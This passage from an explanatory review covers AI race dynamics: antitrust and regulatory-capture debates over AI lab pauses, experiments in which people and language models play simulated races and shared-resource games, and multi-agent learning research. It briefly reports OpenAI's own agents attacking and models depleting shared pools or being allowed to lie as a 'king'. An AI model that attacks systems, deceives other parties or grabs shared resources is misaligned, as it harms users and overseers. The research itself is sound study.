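The companies also could not count on safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the alternative were a catastrophe, but a company would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

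The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no agreement, because each responds to what it sees the other do. In practice, moving from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one is the hard part, and antitrust law discourages the conversations that could help. That caution is justified, because the threat of a return to all-out competition that can keep two firms pacing can also keep cartel members from cutting prices. The model leaves out customers, who would share the losses from slower progress.

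Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

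Felstead opposes a general exemption too, but he supports a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. He thinks the simplest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Laws that slow everyone down could also protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative argues that new companies could not afford the burdens Amodei proposes, and it questions the independence of the evaluators. One evaluator, METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine reports that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1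 billion over five years.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks later said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

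According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies differently, arguing that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas a wary public is watching the debate about AI. That makes capture harder, although technical details may still get less attention than the main proposals.

The critics are right that Amodei's rules would restrict potential competitors, but any effective slowdown has to restrict them. If a third firm entered Fudenberg and Koh's model and always raced, the two original firms could not keep the technology within the safety limit by pacing. So it matters whether the rules restrict dangerous capabilities or impose paperwork on everyone. A limit that applies only to the most capable models would not affect a small company until it reached the frontier. Amodei prefers a limit of this kind, under which developers could not train or deploy models above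 a certain capability without appropriate safeguards.

Amodei also says that states should be free to impose stricter rules and that complying with federal rules should not protect companies from liability. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for either. But in October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

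### Concern about safety or about profit?

A company's decision to slow down or race doesn't prove whether it cares about safety. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down even though they care only about profit, and a company that cares about safety may race only because it expects its rival to.

The pauses of 2026 can be read in the same two ways. OpenAI paused after an attack by its own agents, which gave it legal and commercial reasons, as well as ethical ones, to fix its safeguards. Anthropic's delay gave it time to secure its model weights, which are valuable to the company even if their theft would endanger no one else.

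The timing of Anthropic's announcement has also raised suspicion, because it came eleven days after the company went public on 19 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October prospectus, which listed the delay as a risk for investors. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but this does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

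Tech Trenches also cites an earlier, longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. In this, Anthropic resembled the leader in the pacing equilibrium, which waits while its rival catches up. But Anthropic held back the model's release, and outsiders cannot tell how much it slowed its research during those months.

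## How do people and language models play simulated races and shared-resource games?

Researchers can run a simplified AI race hundreds of times and change one rule at a time, whereas they can't rerun the events of 2026 to see what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done with a different rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with people recruited online who each played a company competing with one other.

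### The rules of the race

In every round, both companies choose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has gone further wins a prize of 100, and the two share it if they tie.

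The companies also receive a small payment each round. Each company gets 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

Speed brings a risk at the end of the race, when a setback may wipe out everything the winner has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. A winner that was unsafe in half its rounds would have a 30 percent risk under the 60 percent maximum. If the companies tie, both face the risk, but a company that loses faces none.

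A single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. A dilemma can arise only from the prize and the setback. The table shows a company's expected total earnings if neither company changes its choice between rounds.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
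| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With a maximum of 10 percent, both companies do slightly better by racing, so they have no dilemma. Above about 13 percent, both do better if both choose safety. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. If racing and safety were the only two plans, a company facing the 60 percent maximum would need to be 68 percent confident that its rival would choose safety for safety to be its own better choice. At the 90 percent maximum, it would need to be only 3 percent confident.

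Players can also gain a lot by mixing safe and unsafe choices. Against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries a 10 percent risk and raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 99.

At the same maximum, the loser can earn more than the winner. A company that is safe in the first round and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 on average, while the winner averages only 11.8 because of the setback. In Tan's model, by contrast, a catastrophe also hits the follower. The experiment therefore tests how people handle a danger to themselves, but leaves out the harm a reckless developer could do to others.

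### What people did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. The prize was worth £2. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. They had also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how much risk they took in the race, but the choices did not predict it.

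The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results. Its participants were more reckless, but 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference between the versions is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their main predictions and then looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just chosen safe development and would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development next, an unsafe move by the opponent raised that chance to about 65 percent.

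Another analysis in the paper allows for the possibility that some pairs were more reckless throughout. In that analysis, the increase is only to about 57 percent and is no longer statistically clear. This may understate the effect, since two players who copy each other also end up behaving alike.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, a 50 percent chance of being unsafe fell to about 43 percent for a player who was a full step ahead. Players who were behind were correspondingly more likely to take risks, much like weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being ahead is in the opposite direction.

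Falling behind is also hard to separate from playing carefully, because safe development is slower. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations, so "drives" in their paper's title is too strong. An experiment could test whether the relationship is causal by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

The researchers then built a model with four strategies. Two always make the same choice, one safe and the other unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's previous move, as tit-for-tat does, but one starts with a safe choice and the other with an unsafe one. Players tend to switch to strategies that earn more and occasionally pick one at random.

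*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same race to language models. It also reports that simulated players who reliably copy success choose unsafe development 99 percent of the time when the maximum is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. Real people's choices changed far less sharply.

Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying almost random to match the human data. In the best-fitting version, a player who sees another strategy with a payoff 50 higher has a 62 percent chance of switching to it, compared with 50 percent if copying were completely random. The model then produces roughly the right averages, but mostly because of this randomness, so the fit is weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

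These participants were individuals playing a stranger for a couple of pounds. A company has shareholders, regulators and far more to lose, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of how a company would act. The more useful result for the debate about AI may be that, contrary to the prediction, a much higher private risk did not make people more careful, even though it greatly reduced how much they stood to lose by trusting the other player.

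### How language models ran the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, compared the human results with those of seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Most are small, inexpensive models rather than their makers' most capable ones. The table leaves out one of the three Gemini models, whose rate was between those of the other two. The table's last column shows which piece of information best predicted a player's next choice.

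| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who is ahead, and by how much |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

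GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but people responded mainly to their opponent's last move, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly did. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its opponent much as people did, but made unsafe choices less than half as often. A player's average rate of unsafe choices is therefore a poor guide to how that player would react to a rival that speeds up.

Claude Opus 5 almost always acted unsafely when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high, which is close to the best joint plan for two copies. Because both copies behaved the same way, the races could not show what Opus 5 would do if it chose safety and its rival kept racing.

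People also varied much more than any single model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven. Three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered nearly all of the Claude games, both beginning with both players choosing safety. Some of this difference is to be expected, because sixty games by one model are more like sixty games by one person than like games by sixty people. The result is mainly a reason not to use copies of a model as stand-ins for a human population.

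A model's behaviour also depends heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that described the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to unsafe choices. The rates in the table therefore describe each model under one prompt, and a company could get very different behaviour from the same model by describing itself differently.

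It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. It never chose unsafe development when the story was about technology, whatever the level of risk, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories with identical rules. The larger models may understand the game better, but nobody gave them the same test.

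### Races with more than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five copies of GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time, so neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as copies were added.

The effect of extra rivals is hard to isolate because adding them also changes the payments. In each round, the companies divide a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and being safe costs 1. If all are safe, each earns 1 when there are two companies, earns nothing when there are four, and loses 0.2 when there are five. If all are unsafe, each earns 2, 1 and 0.8 respectively. The final prize still matters far more than these per-round payments.

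GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33 percent of the time when it was in last place and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. This looks like fear of falling behind, but when the instructions described a risk-loving executive, the leaders made unsafe choices more often. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because unsafe choices put a company in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

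### What models choose in high-stakes stories

The race has only one set of rules, while GT-HarmBench, a collection of scenarios by Cobben and colleagues, puts several of the basic games into stories about AI risks. The researchers matched risks with games and had GPT-5.1 write a scenario for each of the 1,816 matches. They then used the same model to check whether each scenario was realistic and fitted its game, and 1,535 passed.

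In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. To check the collection, two people sorted 30 scenarios by game without seeing any payoffs and agreed on 26. However, the scenarios mostly reflect how one language model depicts such conflicts.

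Fifteen models chose an action for both sides of each scenario. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of the scenarios. The table shows this score for six of the models.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
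| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all fifteen | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Defecting is the dominant choice in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, so a low score means different things in the two games. Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to textbook play, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2 cooperates more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always gains by defecting, than in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the other player can be trusted to do the same. The Chicken scores are high partly because an outcome in which only one side yields often counts as much as one in which both do.

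The models also struggled with Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. They matched in 47 percent of those scenarios, compared with 80 percent when the players had no such disagreement.

More capable models did not reliably score better. Cobben and colleagues have since lost access to two of the fifteen models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may choose differently.

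### How much does the wording matter?

The stories in the standard version contain no numbers. When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs to the text, the models' scores in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. With only the payoffs and no story, the models defected in about 91 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas.

Language models have almost certainly been trained on many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, which usually conclude that a rational player defects. A model given only a table of payoffs may therefore repeat that answer, which is poor evidence of what it would do in a situation it did not recognise. A government or company that consulted a model could get different advice depending on whether its staff described the rivalry in words or in numbers.

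Cobben and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of four models. When their decisions led to the best joint outcome, the models mentioned total welfare 21 percentage points more often and maximising their own payoff 27 points less often. The reasoning may not have caused the choice, since a model can write a justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

The researchers then tested five ways to help players cooperate. They told six models that the players could exchange messages, sign contracts, pay each other, face penalties for breaking an agreement, or receive private recommendations from a trusted mediator. Each method raised the average score above the original 62 percent. The mediator raised it most, by 31 points, and contracts raised it least, by 3.

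The mediator may have succeeded partly because developers train language models to follow instructions, and a recommendation resembles an instruction. A government that distrusted the mediator would not have the same tendency to comply.

In Chicken, messages and contracts led to worse outcomes. Both sides refused to yield 6 percent of the time without them, 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. The rate rose because models that expected the other side to yield often pressed ahead.

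### Can language models share a resource?

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, an early test of how language models manage something that can build up or run out, which none of the games so far contains. Groups of models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river. In the river version, the models run factories, and each unit they produce spoils some of the clean water. The remaining clean water doubles before the next round, up to the original amount. If the river starts with 100 units, the factories can therefore spoil 50 every round indefinitely.

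Pollution in this version works much like overfishing. The factories lose future production, but nobody downstream falls ill, and the river recovers far faster than the atmosphere does from carbon dioxide. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report in *Draining the Energy Commons* that most groups of models still failed to preserve the resource. They set out to find the point at which such failures begin.

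In one simulation, four copies of a model act as electricity users who generate some of their own power. Each needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh from the day. The missing 2.75 kWh can come from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and refills fastest when half full. Each user's instructions are to keep its own electricity supply going. They include a warning that heavy use can reduce the reserve for everyone, but no request to preserve it.

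Together the four need 11 kWh from the reserve per round. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when it could replenish at least that much, but ran it down when its maximum replenishment was 10 or 9.17 kWh.

In the scarcest case, each user could have closed the initial gap by using about 0.46 kWh less than its 10 kWh a night. Instead, over the first twelve rounds, the groups requested 4 to 48 percent more than the reserve's maximum replenishment. By rounds five to seven, the reserve had fallen below half full on average, after which it recovered more slowly. At 15 kWh, it would regain only about 6.9 kWh per round even if heavy use had not damaged its capacity. Averaged over the 24 rounds, the reserve ended each round 39 to 58 percent below half full, depending on the model.

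Free-riding alone does not explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve even in the scarcest case if they valued each round 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, they would deplete it about as badly as the models did. The researchers conclude that the models behaved like impatient users.

Such impatience can be reasonable. A weight of 0.90 suits a user who expects the game to last ten rounds on average, and nobody had told the models that it would last 24. The users also could not talk to each other or see what each of the others had taken. They had none of the monitoring, rules and penalties that Ostrom found in communities that managed a resource well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also review experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and others in which the outcome depended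 on the norms a group formed.

Every group consisted of copies of one model, so all its members could make the same error at once. Mixed groups would not necessarily do better. In GT-HarmBench, pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than models paired with themselves, and most of the loss fell on the more cooperative models.

### When one player has more power

A game with four identical users is a poor model of an industry in which a few companies are far ahead. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues ran with people, in which one player has more power than the rest.

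Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds. In each round, a player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to the original 120 dollars. Taking 3 dollars therefore earns a player 1 dollar but loses it 0.75, a net gain of 0.25. The group loses 2 dollars, and the pool may be smaller in the next round.

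In the basic game, all four players choose at the same time and can take up to 30 dollars each. In the second version, one player is a boss, who has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a king also chooses last and can take everything left. In the fourth, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and may lie. The table shows in how many of five attempts the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

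| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The equal players did much better than most groups in GovSim. One likely reason is that Borah's game immediately rewards players for what they leave in the pool, so they lose little by holding back. That makes the collapses under a boss or king more striking. However, each model played each game only five times, so a single run accounts for the difference between 20 and 40 percent.

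GPT-5 preserved the pool every time it played the boss but never when it played the king, which shows that the limit on the powerful player can matter more than the order of moves. Across the eleven models that Borah tested, the pool tended to collapse sooner when the boss or king took a larger share.

The kings also earned less themselves by taking so much. When GPT-4o-mini was king, it took about 96 percent of what the others had left, and the pool lasted only one round. Even a king who took the whole 120 dollars would earn just 40. When four copies of the same model played as equals, they earned 1,032 in total, or about 258 each.

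In the runs where GPT-4o or o3 survived as king, the model took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last round, when there was no future harvest to protect.

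## Why do agents that learn independently end up in the bad outcome?

The language models in those games were fully trained before the first round. Other researchers start with untrained agents and let them learn a game by playing it repeatedly.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy can be a single probability or a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. A common way to improve it is to estimate how fast the reward would change if each number increased slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The agent moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the reward, then plays again. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

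When several agents learn at once, each can follow the gradient of its own reward while treating the others as fixed, even though they are changing too. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) calls such an agent a naive learner.

### Two learners in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two naive learners play a single round with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and cooperate with probabilities p and q. The first agent's expected payoff is

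3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

The first agent's gradient, the rate at which this payoff changes as p rises, is −(1 + q). It lies between −2 and −1, so it is negative whatever the other agent does. The second agent's gradient, −(1 + p), is also negative, so both agents gradually move towards defection.

If both agents start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and a learning rate of 0.1, each expects a payoff of 2.25. In the first step, each lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.35. If only one had done so, its payoff would have risen to about 2.48, but because both did, each gets 1.93. After four steps neither cooperates, and each gets 1.

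The gradient leaves out the effect on the other agent, whose payoff rises at a rate of 4 − q as p rises. In the same way, the factories don't count the damage they do to their neighbors.

### Why repetition often fails to help

In a repeated game, an agent can respond to defection because its policy can depend on the last round. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Each agent received −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. The agents weighted the next round at 96 percent of the present one, and in this game permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when that weight is at least 50 percent. Yet over 50 training runs, agents that learned independently mostly learned to defect whatever had happened before, and they averaged −1.98 per round.

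*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies a simpler version of the game that helps to explain why. A player who cooperates loses c, and the partner gains b. Let r be the partner's chance of cooperating after the player cooperates minus its chance after the player defects. One more cooperative move loses the player c and brings back br on average, so cooperating more raises the player's payoff only if r is greater than c/b.

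Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. The agent then gains from cooperating only if r, the difference between the partner's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, exceeds one half. If those two probabilities start at random, r is that large only one time in eight. Most agents therefore begin with a partner that reciprocates too little, and they learn to cooperate less whether the partner has just cooperated or defected. As both of an agent's probabilities approach zero, the difference between them also shrinks, so its partner has even less reason to cooperate.

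A naive learner's gradient includes how its partner's current policy responds to each move, but not how that policy will change as the partner learns. The learner therefore gives no weight to the possibility of teaching its partner to cooperate, as methods called opponent shaping do. Governments and companies can at least foresee that a rival will adapt, so the failure of naive learners illustrates the risk of short-sighted adjustment but isn't a prediction of what governments and companies will do.

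Each agent's learning also makes the other's environment unstable, because an agent estimates its gradient from games against a policy that its partner is already changing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) note that standard reinforcement learning often fails in these settings partly because it assumes an environment with fixed rules.

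The problem also occurs in games where the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, none of the naive learners that used exact gradients settled on this equilibrium. When one player favours heads, the other learns to exploit that, so the first has a reason to change again.

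### When cooperating takes skill

In these games an agent cooperates by choosing the right option, but a real fleet or laboratory also has to learn how to carry out its choice. Leibo and colleagues included this learning in sequential social dilemmas, games in which agents move around a small map and cooperation is a property of an agent's whole policy. To test whether a game qualifies, they play cooperative and uncooperative policies against each other and average the rewards for each kind of policy against each kind of opponent. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four averages are ordered like the payoffs in a social dilemma.

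In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and each earns more if both are near the prey when it is caught. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus was larger.

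Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Defection is the harder behavior to learn in Gathering, because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder to learn, because agents must hunt together rather than alone. Because of this difference, which a payoff table doesn't show, more capable agents may become either more or less cooperative.

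Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both of these games, even though patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because firing takes time now and brings extra apples only later.

### Twelve learners in one orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which agents harvest apples from a shared supply. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch with none left stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent with a small orchard to itself learned to harvest sustainably.

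Twelve agents sharing a larger orchard did well for about 900 games, mostly because they were still bad at finding apples. Then they got better at finding them and stripped the orchard early in each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games because the agents started to fight. They too had a beam, which removed its target for 25 steps. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to regrow, and the harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. Without the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard.

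Whether to fight was itself a dilemma. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, but the total harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it. On maps where walls made a region easy to guard, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to preserve a resource. This way of preserving it is not reassuring, because the closest equivalent in an AI race would be the mutual sabotage in Root's model. Sabotage between nuclear powers could lead to war, whereas an agent hit by the beam loses only 25 steps.

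The later Melting Pot suite collects many such games as a common benchmark for learning methods, according to *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024). Yasir and colleagues built eight versions of a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. The two agents get 25 each for reaching the stag together and 2 each for reaching a plant, but an agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1.

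Given the payoffs, hunting the stag is worthwhile if the partner has at least a 12 percent chance of joining in. In five of the eight versions of the game, the agents learned policies that included hunting together. In the other three, all with a stag that moved at random, they almost always settled for plants and a joint reward of about 4 instead of 50. The payoffs were the same in all eight versions, so payoffs that favor cooperation are not enough if agents rarely manage to cooperate while they are still learning.

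### Changing the rewards

If an agent's own reward leads it to defect, its designer can change the reward. The simplest change is to give every agent the group's total. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the total rises at a rate of 3 − 2q as p rises. This rate is always positive, so both agents learn to cooperate. Partial sharing can also work, because cooperation becomes the dominant choice once each agent values the other's payoff more than two thirds as much as its own.

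Sharing rewards works less well in large groups. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that agents then receive rewards for what others did, which makes it hard to learn which of their own actions helped. Some agents learn to be lazy. The designer may also lack access to every agent's rewards, for example because of privacy.

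Hughes and colleagues instead made agents averse to inequality. Each of N agents receives its own reward minus two penalties:

- α/(N − 1) times the total amount by which other agents are ahead of it
- β/(N − 1) times the total amount by which it is ahead of others.

They loosely compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt. In the single-round game, a guilt weight β of 0.6 with no envy reduces the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The gradient becomes 2q − 1, so two naive learners move towards cooperation if both start above one half and towards defection if both start below it. Envy does not help because it further lowers the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

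Envy can help when agents are able to punish each other. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five in two games where an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another's by 50. In Harvest, which resembles the orchard, a single envious agent made the harvest sustainable by punishing those who took too much. However, the group lost much of its reward to the punishments.

Cleanup is closer to a pollution problem. Waste builds up in a water supply, and apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear it. Envy made no difference, since fining an agent for picking apples does not teach it to clean. In groups of five agents with guilt, two regularly cleaned and the total reward was high. Guilt helped because it penalised free-riding at once, long before the apples ran out. Delaying this penalty removed the benefit.

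Agents can also pay each other to cooperate. Suppose each agent in the single-round game makes a binding promise to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector yields 2.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Both therefore cooperate, and the payments cancel out. Even a one-sided promise would help the agent that makes it, because the other would cooperate, the payer would defect, and each would get 2.5 instead of 1.

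A naive learner would have trouble discovering the benefit of paying its partner. A payment is a loss while the partner's policy stays the same, and it brings a benefit only after the partner has learned to respond to it. Agents that learn to make such payments therefore have to take account of each other's learning.

All these remedies assume that a designer controls the agents' rewards, but nobody can rewrite a rival state's interests. One side also cannot solve the problem by changing only its own agents. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents were easy to exploit and had to make up a large part of the group to be effective. The results are therefore more useful to a company that trains many agents to work together than to one that faces a competitor.

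Payments and fines apply to AI developers and states better than guilt does, because they change what a rival gains without needing to change its values. A government can fine the companies under its jurisdiction. Between states, the nearest equivalents are side payments and trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, but a state can refuse the payments and retaliate against the restrictions.

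### When independent learners do cooperate

Naive learning does not always end in defection. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that the results of naive learning in general-sum games depend heavily on where the agents start. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulations in which cooperation persisted at a moderate level when players learned from past play. It also describes a simulation in which cooperation emerged only when players interacted and learned within overlapping neighborhoods.

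The choice of training partners can also determine whether agents learn to cooperate. Weis and colleagues trained agents to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, using a standard method in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with fixed, randomly chosen rules. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. The learners ended up cooperating with each other.

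The agents learned to defect when the researchers removed the fixed players, and also when the agents knew from the start who their opponent was. When opponents vary and an agent doesn't know which one it faces, it has to work out its opponent's rule during the game and adapt to it. This gives the opponent a reason to influence it. Weis and colleagues tested only this one two-player game.

If the two learners were sellers setting prices, cooperation of this kind would be tacit collusion at their customers' expense.

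Wolfe and Plotkin studied a population of 2,500 naive learners, each of which played against all the others. When they all learned at the same rate, they all ended up defecting. When their learning rates varied widely, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

The slow learners made this possible. At first, every agent became less forgiving, and the fast learners also stopped returning cooperation. But some slow learners had changed so little that they still returned it. There were enough of them to make cooperation beneficial again, and the other agents gradually resumed cooperating. After random disturbances, populations with varied learning rates recovered in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates never did.

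A little random noise in the learning process had a similar effect in a large population with equal rates. But two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting, and populations of ten with varied rates had mixed results. A race between two states or a handful of companies is much closer to these small groups than to a population of 2,500.

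## How can agents that anticipate each other's learning reach cooperation?

Opponent-shaping methods account for how an agent's behaviour changes what other agents learn, an effect that naive learners ignore. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first such method for learning agents, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

### Looking one step ahead

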